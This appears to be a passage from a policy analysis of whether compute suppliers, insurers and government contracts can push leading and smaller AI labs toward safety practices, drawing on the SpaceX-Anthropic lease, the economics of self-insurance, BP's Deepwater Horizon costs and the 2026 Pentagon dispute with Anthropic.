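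Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, SpaceX can give notice for any reason, so it could cut off a customer because it considered them dangerous or for commercial reasons. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* notes that the short term lets SpaceX reclaim the capacity if it needs more to train Grok. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel and then offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the cancellation clause works both ways, because SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap and plentiful.

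As Palihapitiya's scenario illustrates, a supplier with the power to withdraw can demand money, and each safety concession it asks for is likely to reduce the price it can charge. Musk's posts also set no standard that a developer could meet in advance. He called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal, then approved of the company after meeting its staff, so he appears to have relied on a personal impression. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed its safety practices to get the lease.

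### How hard would it be to replace a supplier?

SpaceX could do a lot of damage to Anthropic if it stopped supplying it with compute. Anthropic expected its SpaceX bill to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, or $9.3 billion a quarter, which is nearly as much as it spent on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

Anthropic has prepared for trouble with individual suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has built software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and across several cloud companies. This makes it easier to switch suppliers if another one has capacity to sell. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for losing the SpaceX site at three, six and twelve months.

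Recent experience suggests that labs can replace lost compute, but at a higher price. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year deals. This was one of two main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The other was $2.0 billion in charges for a programme that matches donations. Anthropic had the cash to pay the higher price, but a smaller lab in the same position would have had to do without the compute. Reflection AI, a much younger developer, also rents compute from SpaceX, under a contract with an exit clause similar to Anthropic's.

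Money may not be the main constraint for the leading labs. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier compute. If so, a scarce block of working chips could be worth more to a leader than its market price, and early access to chips would be a better reward than the same amount of cash. This is the strongest reason to think that compute could still bind a very rich lab.

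However, a supplier must be willing to withhold the chips, and most have reasons not to. Losing Anthropic would cost SpaceX a large part of its income. Oracle is in a similar position with OpenAI, which accounts for all of the roughly $300 billion in AI contracts that AIStockWire attributes to Oracle. Google, Amazon and Microsoft depend less on Anthropic's payments, which are less than 5% of each company's revenue, but all three benefit from its success in other ways. They own shares in Anthropic, use its models and offer them to their cloud customers. Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Amazon has a reason to care about safety because an accident at Anthropic could destroy much of that value, but cutting off Anthropic's compute could also destroy much of it.

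The investors also have little power to vote for caution. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares and a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The agreements also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, unless the investor waives its cap. Any influence these companies have over Anthropic's safety decisions must therefore come largely from their roles as its suppliers and as sellers of its models.

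Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell AI products that compete with those of the labs they supply. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own need for compute first, and that they may learn things about its business that help them compete. A safety condition on supply would create a similar problem. If Google refused to supply Anthropic after a failed test, it would be hard to tell whether Google was protecting the public or DeepMind. An outside standard applied by someone other than the supplier would reduce that suspicion. As far as is publicly known, no such arrangement governs these contracts.

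Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on rivals through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the equipment. Its rent over the five-year leases comes to $125.2 billion, excluding interest. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt that normally carries 9% yearly interest, in place of cash rent. The programme would weaken the influence of Google, Amazon and Microsoft over Anthropic, but Anthropic still would not own its compute as Google does. It would instead owe money to landlords and lenders, who also have little reason to favour a pause.

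Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest renters, will outbid other users because they can earn more from each processor. That has not happened yet. In late 2025, the five best-supplied developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so a smaller lab with money could still rent from a large market. If the prediction is right, the leaders will become harder to replace as customers, while smaller labs will struggle more to find affordable chips to rent. Compute would then be a stronger incentive for smaller labs than it is now and a weaker one for the leaders, even though neither group owned much.

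### Public compute is too small to sway a leader

A government could offer compute itself, without asking a cloud company to threaten anyone, but existing public schemes are tiny compared with a frontier lab's computing capacity. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia processors, each roughly equal to an H100. At the end of that year, OpenAI was using about 320 times as much computing power as Isambard-AI. The British government plans to expand the Resource twentyfold by 2030, but twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would equal only about 6% of OpenAI's 2025 capacity.

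The European Union has larger machines. JUPITER in Germany, which opened in 2025, has about 24,000 processors of the same generation, or 1.4% of OpenAI's capacity. The EU also runs "AI factories" that give startups and small firms access to public supercomputers, and it plans much larger sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The American scheme, the National AI Research Resource, began as a pilot in 2024 and mainly serves researchers and teachers. Companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia provide part of its capacity. In California, a 2025 state law created a group to design an equivalent, CalCompute, and gave the group until January 2027 to report.

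These schemes select users mainly by type of organisation and project merit, though a government could add a safety condition for companies that apply.

The value of a typical award would limit how much a government could ask in return. Applicants to Britain's Sovereign AI fund requested an average of about 335,000 processor-hours per application. If the processors were equivalent to H100s, OpenAI's 2025 fleet could do that much work in about 12 minutes, and the work requested in all the applications in less than two days. At an illustrative $3 an hour, the average request was worth about $1 million. That might persuade a startup to complete some inexpensive tests, but it would not cover the $5 million in fixed costs assumed in the worked example.

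Offsetting a leader's losses from a delay would take far more compute than a government could provide. If a month's delay costs the leader $1 billion, a government compensating it in compute at the same price would have to provide about 333 million processor-hours. Isambard-AI would need to run at full capacity for seven years to supply them.

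## Can the leading labs do without insurers?

Insurance should be one of the easiest rewards for the richest developers to replace, because a lab that loses its insurer can pay for accidents itself, while one that loses a chip supplier has to find other chips. The richest developers can probably manage without insurance for ordinary losses. They may have to do so for catastrophic losses, because insurers don't sell enough cover.

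### How an insurer can demand safety

A liability insurer pays when its customer harms someone else, so it has a reason to want fewer accidents. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), a shorter article based on the same research, describes how insurers act on this. They can charge careful firms a lower premium and inspect their customers, as cyber insurers do when they continuously scan a customer's systems for weaknesses. They can also refuse to sell a policy until the customer takes certain precautions, and refuse to pay a claim if the customer broke the terms, for example by acting recklessly. An AI insurer could require a developer to let outsiders attack each model before release.

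Even crude pricing can have some effect. An insurer that can't tell a careful lab from a careless one can still base the premium on the lab's size and how widely customers use its models. The lab then pays more as it deploys more, although taking precautions doesn't lower its premium.

Insurance can also make a firm less careful because someone else pays for its mistakes, a problem known as moral hazard. And insurers want to reduce claims, which does not always reduce harm. Trout describes cyber insurers providing lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written record might prove negligence. As a result, the company learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two sceptics Trout's article responds to, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages safety. Trout is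 more hopeful, but only when firms already have too little reason to be careful and the insurer works hard at prevention.

An insurer's demands carry weight only if the lab wants the policy.

### What cover is worth to a rich firm

Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a certain payment. Economists call the most that a buyer would pay for this certainty, on top of the average loss, the risk premium. A standard approximation is

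risk premium ≈ ½γσ²/W.

W is the buyer's wealth, and γ measures how strongly the buyer dislikes risk. σ² is the variance of the loss, which measures how widely the loss varies around its average.

Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of losing $100 million. Its average loss is $10 million, and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × ($100 million)². With γ = 2, the risk premium is about $0.9 million for a firm with $1 billion, but only about $7,000 for a firm with $130 billion, roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI each hold.

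An insurer has to charge more than the average loss to cover its own costs. If it adds $500,000 to the premium, the policy still leaves the smaller firm about $400,000 better off, so the firm would accept safety conditions costing up to that amount. The larger firm would be better off without the policy, even if it came with no conditions.

The formula may overstate what insurance is worth to large companies. Shareholders who own shares in many companies can ignore one company's bad luck, and Trout treats firms as typically indifferent to risk, which would make the risk premium zero. But a large loss can still force a firm to borrow at a bad time or abandon its plans, so some aversion to risk is reasonable.

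The result also depends on the loss being small compared with the firm's wealth. The risk premium grows with the square of the loss, so a loss 200 times as large makes the premium 40,000 times as large. Under the formula, the firm with $130 billion would have a risk premium of about $280 million for a 10% chance of losing $20 billion. Even a leader would then have a strong reason to buy cover if an insurer offered it.

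Very small labs may have the weakest reason to insure against a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it has. Take a lab worth $200 million with a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, but the lab's own expected loss is only $2 million, since bankruptcy would leave its victims with the rest. An insurer covering the full harm would have to charge at least $200 million, the lab's entire value. Such a lab, which lawyers call "judgment-proof" because it can't pay for the harm it causes, would do better financially to stay uninsured unless customers or the law required cover.

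### Why large firms still buy insurance

Many very large companies buy insurance even though they could absorb most losses. The usual explanation, which Trout takes from earlier research, is that insurers specialise in preventing losses and managing claims, so a large company may still want an insurer's inspectors and claims staff.

Customers can also insist on insurance. According to Trout, general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, so if every insurer turned it away, it could lose sales worth far more than the cover itself.

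This gives insurers some influence over leaders, but probably not much over how they handle extreme risks. Customers ask for ordinary commercial policies, and a lab can switch insurers if one asks for too much. A rich lab can also give customers its own guarantee. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Such a promise is worth much more from a company with $131 billion than from a startup.

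Executives may be less willing than customers to go without outside insurance. Sellers also notes the rising cost of Anthropic's directors' and officers' insurance, which protects executives when someone sues them personally. They have reason to want outside cover however rich the company is, because they may need it most when the company can't pay. An insurer could in theory ask about safety before selling this cover, but there is no public evidence that one has changed a leading lab's plans this way.

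A discount would achieve little on its own. Trout assumes that American property and liability insurers charge an average of 2% to 3% of the amount they cover. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost $6 million to $9 million a year. In the earlier example, a 30-day delay costs the invented leader about $1 billion if it puts a fifth of revenue at risk, so free insurance would pay for four to seven hours of delay. AI cover may be much more expensive than average, but even at ten times the price, the saving would pay for less than three days. That might be enough to persuade a leader to run some extra tests.

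### Which labs could pay for a $20 billion accident?

In the December 2025 paper, Trout asks which developers could pay if a court held them liable for $20 billion, an estimate of the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies hold several.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would benefit if more labs bought insurance. The paper states that the company did not fund the research, and Trout completed the work before joining. A bigger problem is that the paper's financial figures, mostly from the first half of 2025, are badly out of date.

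| Developer | Could it pay $20 billion? Trout's view on 2025 figures | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| xAI | Probably, with Elon Musk's backing | Very likely, as part of SpaceX |
| OpenAI | Unclear; it might have to raise money | Yes, from about $130 billion in funds |
| Anthropic | Probably not, unless investors stepped in | Yes, from $131 billion in funds |
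| Mistral, Cohere and Imbue | Probably not | Probably not |

Anthropic's finances have changed most. Trout put its annualized revenue at about $2 billion, a fortieth of its October 2026 run rate. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that by the end of June 2026, the company had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. A $20 billion bill would take about 15% of the $131 billion Mowshowitz reports.

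OpenAI could also pay, but it is spending quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. In February it had expected to burn only about $25 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026), a Chinese financial report. A $20 billion bill would equal six months of cash burn at the rate expected for 2027.

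OpenAI can still raise money. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a November deal that valued the company at more than four times the $300 billion in Trout's paper. But investors may be much less willing to provide money after a disaster. Trout warns that they might instead try to sell their shares or recover their money, which could bankrupt the company.

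SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June 2026, according to the timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Among the smaller labs, Imbue's annualized revenue in 2025 was under $10 million, Mistral's about $30 million and Cohere's about $100 million. They would have needed extraordinary growth since then to be able to pay $20 billion.

These differences in wealth explain Trout's finding that insurers could correct the incentives of smaller labs more reliably than those of the largest ones. Suppose an accident causes $500 billion of harm. A lab with $200 million could pay 0.04% of it, and $20 billion of insurance would raise that to about 4%, a hundredfold increase. A company with $130 billion could already pay 26%, and the same policy would raise that only to 30%. The insurer would take on most of the small lab's liability and have a strong reason to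 inspect the lab closely.

But the small lab would first have to afford the policy. At 2% to 3% of the amount covered, $20 billion of insurance would cost $400 million to $600 million a year, at least twice what the lab is worth. A lab that can't afford the policy will go without, or close if the law requires one, even though insurers might correct its incentives very well once it had cover. Cover for $50 million would be much more affordable and would still give an insurer a reason to inspect, but it would leave nearly all the losses from a catastrophe uninsured.

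Trout does not think inability to pay is the industry's main problem, and was surprised to reach this conclusion. Trout suspects that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, because competition and overconfidence influence them more. This is only a thought experiment, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since accumulated more than $80 billion, and both still compete fiercely.

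An insurer might influence the leading labs in ways that don't depend on whether they can pay. In Trout's example, a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for doing so, while a company that insures the whole street benefits from every house it protects. Likewise, an insurer that covered several leading labs would gain from safety research that prevented accidents at all of them. This depends on the labs sharing an insurer. Trout doubts they would choose to, and so favours requiring it by law.

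### Is self-insurance a choice?

Self-insurance means paying for losses from one's own funds. A firm may choose it because insurance costs more than it is worth, or may have to because no insurer will sell it enough cover. The risk-premium formula describes only the first case.

In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to Dey's summary for Reuters. One person said the true amount was much lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from lawsuits. OpenAI had discussed setting aside investors' money, perhaps in a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. It had roughly $60 billion from investors at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, so $300 million would be 0.5% of that.

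Insurers' main worry was that many losses could happen at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the insurance broker that OpenAI used, said the industry lacked enough capacity to cover companies that build AI models. Stocktwits' *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits* quotes him as saying that insurers can't afford a mistake that becomes a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". A home insurer can cover thousands of houses because few burn down in the same week, but a flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day.

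Existing policies limit this danger for the insurer. Trout says they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Policies also cap the payment for each incident, so if the cap is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

Anthropic gave a similar warning a year later in its prospectus, which states that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm from AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). One insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning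 is consistent with what Aon said about supply. But companies list many unlikely dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so it doesn't reveal how much cover Anthropic tried to buy.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and Sellers reports that it had to pay part of this itself because its insurance didn't cover the full amount. It paid one instalment of $450 million in August 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and owes another of the same size by September 2027. The settlement equals three-quarters of the annualized revenue that Trout gives for Anthropic in 2025, but only about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Self-insurance became far easier for the company within about a year, at least for losses of this size.

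For now, insurers have little influence over the leading labs, whether the labs don't want the cover they could buy or want more than they can buy. A lab that doesn't want cover has little reason to accept an insurer's conditions. But a lab that wants more might accept conditions from any organisation able to insure very large losses, which its own captive insurer cannot do.

A captive does not solve this problem, because it only rearranges the company's own money. It also can't inspect the company independently, because the company owns it. Trout says companies such as Google and Microsoft already use captives, and expects major AI developers to use them for catastrophic risks if ordinary insurers exclude those risks. Smaller competitors would then have to pay very high premiums or go without cover.

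A small lab that went without cover would be exposed to losses but free from an insurer's safety conditions. Insurance can bind smaller labs only where insurers will sell to them, which today mostly means cover for small and medium product accidents. For catastrophic risks, neither small labs nor leaders currently have to satisfy an insurer.

### What happened when BP insured itself

The oil company BP had both reasons for insuring itself. *Corporate Insurance Strategy* (Neil Doherty and Clifford Smith, 1993) explains why BP rejected the usual advice to absorb small losses and insure against large ones. It bought outside insurance mainly for losses below about $10 million, because insurers could handle these frequent local claims efficiently. It mostly insured itself against larger losses, because its own engineers understood the risks of refineries and rigs better than insurers did.

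BP could easily afford losses of up to about $500 million, since its equity was worth around $35 billion. With γ = 2, the formula gives a risk premium of only about $640,000 for a 10% chance of losing $500 million, compared with an average loss of $50 million. BP therefore chose to insure itself against losses between $10 million and $500 million. It had little choice but to do the same for larger losses, because the market offered little cover above $500 million.

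In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP eventually put its total costs at about $65 billion. A $500 million policy would have covered less than 1% of that. BP promised $20 billion for a compensation fund, suspended its dividend and sold oil fields and other assets worth tens of billions of dollars. Its shares lost more than half their value in ten weeks, but the company survived and kept paying claims.

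The disaster does not show that self-insurance made BP careless. A presidential commission blamed management failures at BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. Transocean, which owned the rig, had $750 million of liability cover from outside insurers, but this did not prevent the failures. An insurer with $65 billion at stake might have inspected the well much more thoroughly, but no insurer would have taken on that much risk.

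A leading AI lab might find it harder than BP to survive a loss of that size. BP had oil fields to sell, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and much of their value lies in their models, brands and staff. Trout points out that such assets are hard to sell when a company fails, and that employees in California are free to leave for a competitor. The labs have a great deal of cash, but they have promised much of it to suppliers. A $65 billion bill would take half of Anthropic's $131 billion, and another $70.7 billion in purchase and lease obligations falls due within 12 months. Anthropic could meet both only if its customers kept paying or investors provided more money, and a serious accident might drive away customers and investors alike.

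## How much do the leading labs need government contracts?

A government can refuse to buy from a developer that rejects its terms and press its other suppliers to drop that developer. The American government did both to Anthropic in 2026. The dispute is the best available evidence of how far a government customer can move a leading lab. But the government wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's model, so the dispute doesn't show whether a leading lab would be more careful to win a contract.

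### What the Pentagon wanted and why Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms. By January 2026, the military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work. Throughout, Anthropic prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model.

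In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

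Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon's main concern was that a supplier might interfere with lawful military operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to change Claude's guardrails. Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds,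 arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic said it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Before the Pentagon imposed the label, he also told it that Anthropic had no objection to the operation the executive had asked about.

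### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco struck down the label issued under the older law and ruled against Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, saying "I think we are very close here".

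On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges split 2–1. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under this law even if it has good intentions. It accepted that Anthropic might have no remote "kill switch", but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't use old versions forever. It also rejected the retaliation claim because it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

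Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to stop deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the majority's reading could give the government a way to coerce its suppliers.

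Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including anything contractors build into them, but not forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take it because that court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

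### The contract was small, but the penalty was not

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, if spread evenly over two years. That was a noticeable share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but the company has since grown so quickly that the contract now hardly matters financially. The 2025 figure below comes from Trout, the two middle figures from Particle News, and the last, the October run rate, from EconoTimes.

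| Date | Anthropic's annualized revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About $2 billion | 5% |
| February 2026 | About $14 billion | 0.7% |
| June 2026 | $47 billion | 0.2% |
| End of October 2026 | About $81 billion | 0.1% |

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, the contract's full $200 million equaled about five days of the company's revenue, and by October it equaled less than one day of revenue.

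The label threatened much more than this contract. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales* reports that the company's executives told the courts in March they expected to immediately lose over $150 million a year from existing and anticipated Pentagon contracts. If defence contractors left too, Anthropic could lose much or all of its public-sector business, which it had expected to bring in more than $500 million a year. Its finance chief estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue across all customers by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times what the contract could pay in a year.

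Some of the damage came from customers with no obvious connection to the military. Anthropic said the dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. One financial technology company halved a planned $10 million contract, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. A partner replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales.

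Hegseth's order could even have threatened Anthropic's computing supply. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the suppliers Anthropic can least easily replace, all sell services to the American military, so a literal reading would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The formal label was narrower, and Inc.'s *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Google both concluded they could keep working with Anthropic outside defence.

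The executives' forecasts were probably on the high side, because Anthropic was trying to persuade judges that it faced serious harm. Lin also suspended the government's measures under the older law on 26 March, before they could have their full effect. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $81 billion in October, but it might have grown even faster without the label, which Anthropic says has cost it billions. In its prospectus, the company warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

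### How far did the pressure work?

The Pentagon did get Anthropic to agree to drop most of its restrictions. This fits the formula for when a reward binds, since the company presumably had much less to lose by giving up these lesser restrictions than by giving up the last two. But the contract's value may not have been why Anthropic agreed, because the company also says it wants to support national security.

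Money doesn't easily explain why Anthropic refused to go further. Hegseth had warned that he would also cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, so Anthropic knew it might lose much more than one contract. If the executives' estimate is right, it risked at least $2 billion when its annualized revenue was about $14 billion. It may have valued the two limits more than that money. It may also have expected the courts to block the penalty, or feared losing staff and customers if it gave in. Anthropic told the district court that removing the limits would undermine its founding purpose, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

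A government might need less pressure if it asked for more safety. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up something the company cared about, so B, the company's gain from complying apart from any contract, was negative. B would probably be positive for a request for more testing, since Anthropic already tests its models and says it values safety. It would be lower for a lab that sees testing mainly as a delay. Anthropic's refusal therefore doesn't show that a leading lab would reject a safety condition, or that such a condition would work on a lab with other priorities.

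In the worked example, a 30-day delay that put a fifth of revenue at risk cost the invented leader about $1 billion. At that rate, $100 million a year from the Pentagon would compensate for about three days of delay, and $500 million from all public-sector customers for about 15 days. A penalty that put $2 billion at risk would match the cost of about two months' delay. Losing the government's own business is therefore too small a threat to influence when a leader releases a model, but losing access to thousands of contractors might be enough.

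However, Lin's ruling makes such a broad penalty much harder to impose. She found that the older law gave Hegseth no power to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. A government that wanted to use a similar boycott to enforce safety would probably need new legislation. It has a much stronger legal basis for setting conditions on its own purchases. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms.

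Needing Claude also weakened the government's position. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official concedes that the military would have trouble replacing Claude quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government work. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, while the government was still defending the label in court. A lab can refuse a reward more easily if it has an alternative, and likewise a buyer can threaten to leave only if it has an acceptable substitute. A government therefore finds it harder to exclude a lab that is further ahead of its rivals.

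### Do other developers depend more on governments?

The Pentagon could partly rely on Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI won a contract with the same $200 million ceiling in June 2025, and Google and xAI won theirs in July. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers and that they had never raised its concerns. xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work that month, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

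OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, although it let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Amodei disputed this in an internal memo that The Information published, calling the deal's safety arrangements "safety theater". Either way, OpenAI found wording that the Pentagon would accept, which made Anthropic easier to replace. A government could use the same competition to promote safety. If at least one leading lab accepted its safety standard, the government could buy from that lab and exclude the others.

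The contract money is a small share of the other leaders' revenue. At OpenAI's November run rate of roughly $50 billion, $100 million a year is about 0.2% of revenue. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, it is less than 0.03%. The contract was more significant for xAI, which had trouble attracting customers to Grok. Its parent company, SpaceX, also launches satellites and spacecraft for the military and NASA. This gives the government more influence over SpaceX than an AI contract alone would, but only if officials are willing to put unrelated programmes at risk.

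The same amount of money would matter far more to a smaller lab. On Trout's figures, $100 million a year would have equalled Cohere's annualized revenue in 2025 and been more than three times Mistral's. Smaller labs usually win smaller contracts, but even $10 million a year would have been a tenth of Cohere's revenue and a third of Mistral's. That $10 million would be about 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue today.

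Several smaller labs have sought government customers. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral, and the Canadian government has agreed to work with Cohere on using AI in public services. In Germany, Aleph Alpha developed an assistant for civil servants in the state of Baden-Württemberg. These agreements don't show how much of each lab's revenue comes from governments, so the case that smaller labs depend more on governments rests mainly on the size of the contracts relative to the labs' revenue. That case is strongest for labs that sell mostly to large organisations. A smaller lab that sells mainly to consumers may not need a government contract.

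Governments can also depend on labs. A European government that wants a domestic supplier has very few to choose from, so Mistral may have more bargaining power with the French state than its size suggests. If so, France might hesitate to exclude the company from contracts for failing a safety test, just as the Pentagon found Claude hard to give up.

### What a contract brings besides money

Government work brings some benefits that even a lab with $131 billion can't buy elsewhere. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets it support classified projects. In June 2025, the government approved Claude for work that requires the highest level of cloud security for unclassified information. But these approvals have limited value because they mainly help a company win more government business.

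Government contracts are also slow to obtain. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months of vetting, a long time for a startup to wait for its first contract. A smaller lab could avoid some of this delay by selling through a cloud company or defence contractor that already has approval. Anthropic initially supplied its government models through partners. A demanding process, like the fixed cost of an audit, could exclude the smallest labs even though a contract would be worth most to them.

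Governments could use purchasing to strengthen other safety measures. In addition to audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend that government buyers require frontier AI companies to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks. A smaller lab that wanted the contract would then also have to satisfy an insurer. A leader could comply easily unless the government required more cover than insurers now sell.

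A contract can also improve a company's reputation, although the evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's loss of its government work. Banks and other private customers became more cautious after the label, which suggests that some of them rely on the government's judgement of whether a supplier is reliable. Approval might therefore help a little-known lab more than a famous one. A public accusation could hurt both, and a leader has more private business to lose.

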